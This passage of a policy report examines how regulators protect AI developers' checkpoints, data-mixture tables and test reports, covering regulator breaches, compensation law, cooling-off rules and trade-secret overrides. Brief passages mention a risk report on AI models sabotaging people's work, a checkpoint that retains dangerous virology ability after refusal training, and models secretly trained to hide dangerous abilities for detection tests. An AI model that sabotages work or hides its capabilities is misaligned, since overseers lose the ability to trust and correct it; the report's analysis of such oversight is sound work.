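If inspectors leave everything with the developer, a company under investigation keeps the evidence. Outside experts have pressed for better terms. A September 2026 letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Government testers may also have classified questions, which they may not want to put on a company's computers or even in an enclave that researchers might learn to break.

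Requiring developers to keep records could address much of the inspectors' objection without giving the government a copy. The developer would have to store its checkpoints for several years, while the agency kept only the digests. If the agency returned, it could use the digests to confirm that each file was the original and to identify any that were missing. The 100 full checkpoints in the example total 140 TB, a trivial amount of storage for a frontier developer. The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to keep unredacted documents, but not checkpoints.

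Such a duty would work less well against a developer willing to break the law. If the developer deleted a checkpoint that showed when a dangerous ability appeared, the agency could prove the deletion and perhaps impose a fine, but it would still not know what the checkpoint could do. The case for a government copy is therefore strongest when officials already have reason to suspect the company, and copying one or two checkpoints would usually be enough.

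## When a regulator leaks or misuses what it has seen

Hackers could steal a government's copy of a checkpoint by breaking into the computers that hold it. Since 2016, hackers have stolen company secrets from regulators of securities, medicines, banks and insurance, and one intrusion went unnoticed for almost two years.

### The breaches

The SEC runs EDGAR, the database in which American listed companies file their results. Companies could send test filings first to check that the system accepted the format, and some put real, unpublished earnings in them, although the SEC did not need real earnings for the test. In 2016 a Ukrainian hacker got past EDGAR's login controls and copied these files. Traders used them to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements, making at least $4.1 million, according to charges announced by the SEC (2019). The investors on the other side of those trades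 lost out. According to FIA, a futures industry association, the SEC discovered the intrusion in 2016 but did not realise until August 2017 that anyone might have profited from it.

A cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency in late 2020 lasted about two weeks, its director said in SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack ‘Won’t Affect Vaccine Delivery Timeline’: EMA*. The hackers mostly wanted files on COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna confirmed that the intruders had accessed documents about their submissions (Mezher 2021, *Cyberattack*). BioPharm International's *EMA Launches Investigation into Cyberattack* (2020) quotes BioNTech's statement that nobody had breached its own systems or Pfizer's. Some of the documents appeared online in January 2021, and the EMA warned that the hackers had altered some of its internal emails in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone could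 alter a stolen AI test report in the same way. If the tester had already published a cryptographic digest of the report, it could at least prove that the altered version was not the original.

The intrusion at the OCC lasted much longer, from May 2023 to February 2025, and gave hackers access to more than 100 email accounts and about 150,000 emails, according to Banking Dive, citing Bloomberg. The OCC (2025) admitted that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances and blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". It told bank chief executives that Microsoft had spotted the activity and alerted the agency. The breach also disrupted supervision, because JPMorgan and BNY stopped sending the agency information electronically (Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025)). A source told Banking Dive that Citi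 did not need to change its practices because it did not send classified information by email.

In late May 2026, a criminal group called ShinyHunters began exploiting a flaw in Oracle software and broke into the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates American state insurance regulators. The NAIC noticed the breach on June 11. After it ignored a ransom deadline, the group published 3.1 TB of data that the group said it had stolen, according to *Terabytes of data dumped on the dark web after US insurance regulator* (Sellers, 2026). The NAIC and the group disagree about what the data contains, but the NAIC (2026) accepts that the group took confidential credit ratings. Some rating agencies then cut off their data feeds. For two months the NAIC could not publish many of the risk grades that insurers use in their accounts.

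On October 22, 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, detected a cyberattack by hackers who used an AI tool. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll and other staff systems for more than ten days. The Commission confirmed the attack four weeks later, after Politico had reported it. It was the third cyber incident the Commission had disclosed that year (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The attack exposed the names and email addresses of people who used the EU Academy website (Kovacs, 2026, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*).

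Officials can also disclose secrets without being hacked. In December 2020, Belgium's budget state secretary tweeted the confidential prices that the EU had negotiated for COVID-19 vaccines, apparently by mistake. She quickly deleted the tweet, but the list was already public, according to *Transparency in Negotiation of European Union With Big Pharma on COVID-19 Vaccines*.

### What the record means for a checkpoint

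A developer cannot estimate the likelihood of a leak from these cases, because nobody knows how many agencies have kept their secrets safe or how many have lost some without noticing. The cases are also a poor guide to how well an agency would protect model weights, because the hackers mostly got in through ordinary office systems, such as email, a filing portal and accounting software. Weights on a computer with no outside connection would be much harder to reach. But testers would probably discuss their work by email, so the data-mixture table and the test report may be at greater risk than the weights.

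A checkpoint's size does little to protect it from theft. If ShinyHunters' figure is right, the group took more than twice as much data as the full 1.4 TB training state in the running example. Slow detection is a bigger worry. Hackers read the OCC's email for 21 months, long enough for a rival to finish the half-trained model, sell it and replace it.

The law is not very specific about developers' own security either. The EU's AI Act requires only "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models, which is about as vague as its rule for officials. A voluntary code of practice lists specific measures for developers, such as encrypting stored weights, but there is no similar list for officials. The American state laws set no minimum standard for securing weights. A sensible rule would require an agency to store a checkpoint at least as securely as its owner does. That could be expensive.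 In 2017 the SEC's chairman told Congress that private firms spent far more on technology and security than his agency did.

Regulators may also disclose breaches more slowly than they expect companies to. Banks must tell their regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours of identifying it, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). The OCC reported its own breach to the government's cybersecurity agency but took two weeks to tell the public, and eight weeks to announce that the emails contained sensitive information about banks. A testing agreement could give CAISI a similar deadline for warning the developer of a breach.

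### Compensation in the United States

A developer whose weights leaked from CAISI would struggle to get compensation. A theft by hackers is not normally a taking, because the government has not chosen to use the property. The developer would have to sue for a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. The federal government allows such suits mainly through the Federal Tort Claims Act, which creates several obstacles:

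- The Act excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, which may include how an agency divides its security budget.
- It covers federal employees but not independent contractors.
- The developer must show that a private company would be liable under state law for the same conduct.
- The developer must file a claim with the agency within two years before it can sue.

The policy exception does not protect every mistake. In *Jerome Stevens v. FDA* (2005), a drug maker accused the FDA of posting its trade secrets on the agency's website. The federal appeals court in Washington let the suit proceed because officials had no discretion to disclose trade secrets. That decision would help a developer if an official accidentally published the developer's mixture table. If hackers stole the table from the agency, the developer's best argument would be that the agency had broken a specific, binding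 security rule.

People whose personal data leaks can also sue under the Privacy Act, which protects individuals but not companies. After hackers stole about 22 million people's records from the Office of Personnel Management, victims sued under the Act and reached a $63 million settlement in 2022.

A binding contract could make CAISI liable for losses, but it could not normally promise unlimited compensation, because federal law bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided. Capped compensation would be more realistic, but the cap might be far below the value of the weights.

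### Compensation in the European Union and Britain

Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. Under *Bergaderm* (2000), a claimant must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives individuals rights, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two. The AI Act's secrecy duties probably count as such a rule. After a hack, however, the developer would have to show that the Commission's security was seriously inadequate, which would be difficult because the Act's standard is vague.

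The Union has had to pay damages for a breach of confidence before. Stanley Adams secretly gave the Commission documents about his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission passed on papers that helped the company identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission liable but halved his damages, partly because he had not warned it that the papers could identify him. A developer that fails to mark the most sensitive table in a long file could likewise recover less in damages if the regulator leaks it.

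A developer may also be unable to prove who leaked its secret. In *Kočner v Europol* (2024), private messages leaked after both Europol, the EU's police agency, and the Slovak authorities had held them. The Court found Europol and Slovakia jointly liable and awarded Kočner €2,000, without requiring him to show which of them was at fault. It relied on a special rule in Europol's founding law. The AI Act has no similar rule for secrets that the AI Office shares with national regulators.

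In Britain, a developer could sue for breach of confidence if an official disclosed its secret. Its case would be weaker if hackers stole the secret from the regulator. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court rejected such a claim against a retailer because hackers, not the retailer, had misused the information.

### What a payment cannot restore

Suppose the training run in the example cost $200 million and a rival obtained the halfway checkpoint. The rival would save roughly $100 million, but the developer's loss could be very different, because the developer would still have its model but would lose some of its lead over competitors. A court would have to estimate how long that lead would otherwise have lasted and how much it was worth. Payment could not restore secrecy if the weights appeared online.

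Having to compensate developers may not make an American agency more careful, because the money usually comes from a general Treasury fund, not the agency's own budget. Better protection against leaks is therefore worth more to a developer than a generous right to compensation afterwards.

### Officials and experts who join rivals

A tester who leaves government without taking any files can still remember the largest proportions in the mixture table. Cooling-off rules, which restrict the jobs people can take after leaving a post, mostly address other concerns.

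| Who | Rule after leaving | Can it keep them from a developer's rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior US bank examiners | May not work for a bank they examined for a year | No |
| US federal employees generally, including CAISI's | Limits on representing others before the government | No |
| European Commission officials | Must report new jobs for two years; the Commission may forbid some | Sometimes |
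| Outside experts for the AI Office | No cooling-off period in the implementing regulation | No |
| Members of an EU confidentiality ring | Must report jobs in the same market during the case and for three years after | No |
| UK civil servants | May need approval for new jobs for up to two years | Sometimes, through delays or conditions |

The American rules are mainly meant to stop officials from favouring a future employer or lobbying former colleagues. The British rules come closest to addressing a developer's concern, because they explicitly cover the risk that a firm will gain an improper advantage by hiring someone with sensitive information about its competitors.

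Some people remain bound by secrecy after they leave a regulator, but not necessarily all. EU officials must keep professional secrets for life. The American Trade Secrets Act applies to anyone "being" a federal officer or employee, so it may not cover a tester who discloses a secret only after leaving. The developer could still sue the tester or the tester's new employer under ordinary trade-secret law if it could prove they had used the secret.

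Strict rules on where testers can work afterward would make them harder to recruit, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and most of their potential employers are AI companies. A ban of six months or a year on similar work at direct competitors would be a reasonable compromise, especially if the government paid testers while they waited. A legislature would probably have to create the ban. Developers could not easily impose it on auditors in California, where courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop people from working for competitors.

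### Sharing with other agencies and governments

Each new recipient is another possible source of a leak. Suppose each agency that holds a test report has a 5 percent chance of leaking it while it remains valuable. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one of four agencies leaks it is:

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5 percent

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, if CAISI passes the report to another federal agency, the laws and penalties against unlawful disclosure that cover CAISI's staff also cover that agency's staff. But the Act does not bind the second agency to promises that appear only in CAISI's testing agreement, and it does not limit how that agency uses the report.

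When allied governments share what their inspectors learn, an American company's secrets can depend on the security of a foreign agency to which it never gave them. Since 2017, for example, a written confidentiality commitment has allowed the FDA to give EU regulators trade secrets related to its inspections of drug factories. In 2020, hackers broke into one of those regulators, the European Medicines Agency. The EMA found that the breach was limited to one IT application, so it may not have exposed anything from the FDA.

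A developer could ask CAISI or UK AISI to get its consent before sending technical material abroad. Officials might reasonably insist on an exception for urgent threats. Even then, they could often withhold the architecture file and the weights and just warn an ally that the model helps people make a weapon.

### When the tester is also a customer or an opponent

A government could misuse what it learns from testing a model without revealing any secrets outside government, because it may also want to buy the model, use it for intelligence work or restrict its sale. An agency that knows a model's weaknesses could use them to negotiate a lower price. An intelligence service that learns how to bypass a model's safeguards might prefer to exploit the weakness instead of letting the developer fix it.

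Anthropic's disputes with the US government show how these roles can overlap. After the company disagreed with the Defense Department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. According to RUSI, a disagreement over a security flaw was partly behind the June 2026 export order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came from the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. Even if CAISI's tests played no part, a company in that position would want to know whether officials could use against it what it had shown the testers.

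RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The AI Office at least acts under published powers. A government that tests models voluntarily while pursuing its own military or commercial interests needs to explain more clearly what it will do with the results.

### What a limit on use adds

A duty of secrecy limits who may learn a secret, while a usage restriction limits what people who learn it may do with it. *How to Keep Trade Secrets Secret When Regulators Expect AI Transparency* (Suarez and Haie, 2025) treats usage restrictions as a separate safeguard from nondisclosure agreements. It also advises companies to ask for a right to audit how recipients protect the companies' secrets.

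Under EU competition law, the Commission may use information it obtains in an investigation only for the original purpose. But in *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice allowed officials who come across signs of a different offence to open a new inquiry. If the AI Act had the same rule, the AI Office could not reuse a mixture table from a safety inquiry as evidence in a copyright case. It would have to make a new request with its own justification, which the developer could challenge.

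American law on official statistics goes further. If a company gives an agency information under a promise of confidentiality and only for statistical purposes, the agency cannot use it for a regulatory or law enforcement decision about that company. An employee who willfully gives it to an agency with no right to it can face up to five years in prison. A rule this strict would defeat the purpose of safety testing, because officials need to act on dangerous results. A statute could instead list the permitted safety uses and forbid officials to use the material in purchasing, in developing government models or in unrelated disputes. The limits should also cover anything officials make from the material. Otherwise, an agency could delete a company's checkpoint but keep a model adapted from it.

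A developer may never learn that an agency has broken these limits, because misuse inside government may leave no public sign. Detecting it would require access logs and an independent reviewer, such as an inspector general, with permission to examine every agency that received the material.

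## Testing a claim of secrecy and overriding it for safety

Trade secret protections usually take effect when a company claims to have a secret. Officials then have to decide whether to believe the company, and whether public safety requires disclosing some secrets even if they are real.

### Why companies claim too much

The definition of a trade secret is so broad that a company can nearly always argue that a document contains one. Hattingh points out that often only a court settles whether such a claim is valid, so until then companies have an incentive to treat doubtful claims as valid. Companies have claimed secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workplace diversity figures, and algorithms that American courts used in sentencing.

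Companies also risk little by making a wrong claim. In 2005 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined secrecy claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main American law on industrial chemicals. Companies claimed that something was confidential in about 95 percent of the notices they filed before making a new chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found extensive problems with inappropriate claims in a 1992 study, but it lacked the staff to check many of them. It challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. A company that withdrew a claim lost only a protection it probably never deserved. However, the EPA challenged the claims it most doubted, so the withdrawals don't show that most other claims were false.

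AI companies have made sweeping claims too. Open Future criticises CCIA, a technology trade association, for arguing that developers' secrets must be safeguarded "at all costs" when they summarise their training data under the EU's AI Act. The judge in xAI's challenge to California's training-data law faulted the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

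The best evidence from published safety documents is more favourable to developers. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. METR (2025) found that Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions justified them on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. METR (2026) also read the unredacted risk report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. But Anthropic volunteered for these checks, and a company that redacted too much would be less likely to invite one.

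### How chemicals law tests a claim

Congress rewrote TSCA's secrecy rules in 2016. Under the current U.S. Code, a claim goes through these steps:

1. The company claims secrecy when it files the information. It must state that it has protected the information, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering. A company official certifies that this is true.
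2. The company justifies the claim in writing, unless the information belongs to an exempt category.
3. The EPA normally has 90 days to decide. It must review nearly every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on sale, and at least 25 percent of other claims that need justification. To meet the second requirement, the EPA checks every fourth submission.
4. If the EPA rejects a claim, it gives written reasons and normally waits 30 days before releasing anything. The company can sue during that time, and the EPA must then generally wait for the court's ruling.
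5. Protection lasts ten years from the date of the claim. The company can renew it any number of times but must show that it still needs secrecy.

The rules also cover material that inspectors collect on site. The company must make any claim of secrecy in writing at the time of collection and justify it within ten business days after the inspection ends, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. An AI law could apply almost the same rule to a training log that an inspector takes from a laboratory.

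The exempt categories include manufacturing processes, customers' names and the percentages of each ingredient in a mixture. Companies don't have to justify secrecy claims in these categories, and the claims don't expire after ten years. A data-mixture table is much like a list of ingredient percentages, so an AI law that copied TSCA could let a developer keep the table secret indefinitely without explaining why. Legislators might accept that for most of the table but require a justification for any data relevant to a dangerous ability, such as virology papers.

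Health and safety studies get much less protection. Once a chemical is on sale, the EPA can release a study of its effects even if the company objects, but not the parts that reveal how the company makes the chemical or the proportions in a mixture. Companies and the EPA have argued over whether a study should name the chemical. Without the name, readers can't tell which chemical to avoid. In 2010, when companies were keeping more than 16,000 chemical identities secret, the EPA announced that it would reject most claims that the name was confidential. Industry lawyers urged the EPA to reconsider in an article in Chemical Regulation Reporter (2012).

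TSCA also requires the EPA to disclose even genuine secrets if that is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk, and the EPA may not consider the cost to the company. It normally gives the company 15 days' notice but can skip this if the harm is imminent and substantial. If the EPA bans a chemical, it presumes that secrecy for information about that chemical ends, though the company can argue otherwise.

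The law also allows disclosure to only a few people. A doctor who suspects that a chemical has made a patient ill can learn its identity after signing a confidentiality agreement, and in an emergency the doctor can sign afterwards. Similarly, an AI regulator could tell a hospital network or a software company about a danger it needed to prepare for, without publishing the details.

### What the reviews found

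Denison, who worked for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, complained in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency* that the EPA took three and a half years after the 2016 reform to publish its first decisions on secrecy claims. In the first 667 decisions, the EPA approved 91.3 percent of claims in full and 6.4 percent in part. EDF found that the EPA had given the same explanation 608 times, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had examined the claims closely.

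Later decisions went against companies more often. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives these totals up to April 1, 2025:

| Decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewed claims approved | 6,483 | 61% |
| Some approved, some denied | 1,168 | 11% |
| All reviewed claims denied | 3,042 | 28% |

Companies therefore lost at least part of their claim in about 39 percent of cases. Some may have lost because of poor paperwork, not because the information was public or worthless. Even so, the EPA rejected too many claims for an AI regulator to assume that companies' claims are usually sound.

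The EPA has not kept up with the work. More than 7,000 cases were waiting in April 2025. A comparison with the EPA's earlier figures shows that about 1,950 new cases had arrived in the previous six months, while the agency had decided 464 and closed about 970 that needed no decision. Roughly 5,000 cases must therefore have been waiting for at least six months. The EPA has more than 90 days to review some claims about older chemicals, but it had already extended that deadline from February 2024 to February 2026. Computer problems also delayed decisions it had reached.

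A claim stays in force until the EPA rules on it, which is fair to a company that has done nothing wrong. But if the agency has too few staff to review claims promptly, bad claims stay protected too.

Expiry requires less work from officials. Ten-year claims began to expire on June 22, 2026. According to Mondaq, the EPA has listed expiring claims for companies to check and plans to update the list as more claims near their tenth year. If a company does not ask for an extension, its claim lapses without further notice. The EPA must review every extension request, not just a quarter of them, but it won't release the information if its review is late, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). In 2005, the chemical industry told the GAO that it could accept having to renew claims after five years or more.

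Ten years is too long to keep most AI secrets confidential. A data mixture from 2026 will probably be of little use to a rival in 2036. A term of two or three years would release old material sooner, and a developer that still used the same filtering rule could renew its claim.

### A public-interest limit and a way to contest redactions

California, New York and Illinois let developers redact trade secrets from their published safety documents, but none has a review like the EPA's. Hattingh proposed two changes while legislators were still considering the laws.

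The first would bar a developer from redacting information as a trade secret if it is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks, or about how the developer assesses and reduces them. The developer could still redact the same information to protect public safety or national security. The law could also name items that always stay secret, such as model weights. Hattingh found partial precedents in state law. California denies trade-secret protection to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania can require disclosure of some safety information about storage tanks even if it is a trade secret.

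His second proposal is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends the attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The attorney general evaluates them. The law could make this review compulsory or optional.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to give the public the information.
4. The developer releases the updated document.

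The two proposals depend on each other in practice. If nobody enforced the limit, developers would judge their own secrecy claims. Officials who had only the procedure could reject false claims but could not override genuine secrets that conceal a serious danger. Hattingh considers the limit more important, partly because it would affect what developers can reasonably expect from later laws. Open Future proposes that Europe likewise ask whether the information is a trade secret and, if so, whether the public interest outweighs its secrecy. The European Commission already has a similar power in proceedings that could lead to a fine.

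TSCA suggests one addition: a developer should have time to go to court before officials release a disputed passage.

### Objections to an override

Engineers may stop writing down their doubts if they expect a state to publish them. METR's work gives some support to this worry. When METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report, the company gave it a draft of an internal review and five passages redacted from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic might have been less forthcoming with a reviewer who could publish everything.

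Hattingh's limit would apply only to documents that the developer writes for publication, so engineers' notes and internal reviews would stay private. That answers most of the objection, but Hattingh accepts that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include and how to phrase it. A cautious lawyer could leave out a sensitive fact, and officials would then have no redaction to contest. The law would therefore also need to specify what a safety document must contain.

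Developers also fear helping rivals and hostile states. xAI argued that California's training-data law "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The override would still let developers make proper security redactions, which would cover much of what a hostile state would want. It would protect them less against rivals, because its purpose is to release some commercially valuable information. But disclosure would have to be "necessary", which limits the harm because a developer could keep a secret if a less revealing summary would inform the public well enough.

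Hattingh has acknowledged that disclosure to regulators alone might meet some of the public's need for information about training data. But he notes in his 2026 commentary that people sometimes recognise a risk only after publication, as when researchers discover that a listed ingredient is toxic. This is a good argument for publishing general facts about a model, but a weaker one for publishing exact proportions or weights, because it would justify releasing almost any secret on the chance that someone might find a problem.

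Officials may also be unable to judge the claims. Few lawyers in an attorney general's office could tell whether a filtering rule is new or how much a rival would gain from it. Even the EPA, which has specialist staff, has a large backlog. But an AI regulator would have far fewer documents to review, because there are few frontier developers, and it could hire technical reviewers to do what METR did for Anthropic. Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed claims, so the state should choose the reviewers and make the final decision. If the developer had to prove its claim, officials would not need to work out for themselves why a passage was valuable.

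### A danger that the released model hides

Suppose CAISI tests the halfway checkpoint in the running example and finds that it gives accurate instructions for making a virus more dangerous. The developer later trains the model to refuse such questions, and the released version does. The model may still have the ability, and a skilled user might find a way to bring it back. The developer mentions the finding in its public risk summary but redacts it as a trade secret.

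Like other embarrassing test results, this finding would probably make a weak trade secret even without an override. Hattingh's limit would settle the matter, because nobody can judge the extent of the risk without knowing about the finding. The public needs to know what kind of help the checkpoint gave, whether the released model might still give it, and how well the safeguards have worked in tests. It doesn't need the weights, the proportion of virology papers in the training data or the questions that produced the instructions. A summary of a few sentences would be enough, as long as officials could check it against the full results.

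The right time to publish depends partly on whether the developer can still fix the problem. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, officials could briefly delay publication while the developer strengthens the safeguards. If anyone can download the weights, no later fix will reach every copy, and attackers could learn from a warning which model to target. That risk might justify withholding some details for public safety, but the developer's commercial interests should not affect the decision.

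The override would fail if the developer never mentioned the checkpoint in its summary. Illinois's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover such an omission. A clearer rule would require developers to report any dangerous ability found during training unless they can show they have removed it.

### A safety test that is itself a secret

Suppose the developer has invented a fast, cheap way to find hidden dangerous abilities, and a competitor could rebuild the test from a one-sentence description. The developer announces that its new model passed but redacts everything about the method. The public needs to know the result and whether the test is reliable. A summary can give the result, but it can't explain why the test works without revealing the secret.

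TSCA would offer this secret little protection. The exceptions that keep parts of health and safety studies confidential cover how a company makes a chemical and the proportions in a mixture, not how the company tests for harm. Hattingh suggests that an AI law could likewise require publication of "descriptions of techniques used for safety testing necessary to assess their adequacy".

An independent reviewer could often make it unnecessary to disclose a test's method by measuring how well the test works. Suppose the reviewer prepares 40 models and secretly trains 20 of them to hide a dangerous ability. If the test catches 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags one of the other 20, the reviewer can publish a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent without describing the method. Readers would learn more from these figures than from a vague summary of the technique. The figures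 would be less reliable if the 40 models were much smaller than the one on sale, so the reviewer would also have to publish the models' sizes.

If the developer refused such a review, the case for publishing the method would be much stronger, because the public would have no other way to judge the result. Publication would also let other developers use the test, which could make their models safer. But companies might invest less in new safety tests if they expected to lose them to competitors. If officials want every developer to use the test, the government could buy the rights and publish it. That would pay the inventor and avoid a lawsuit over a taking.
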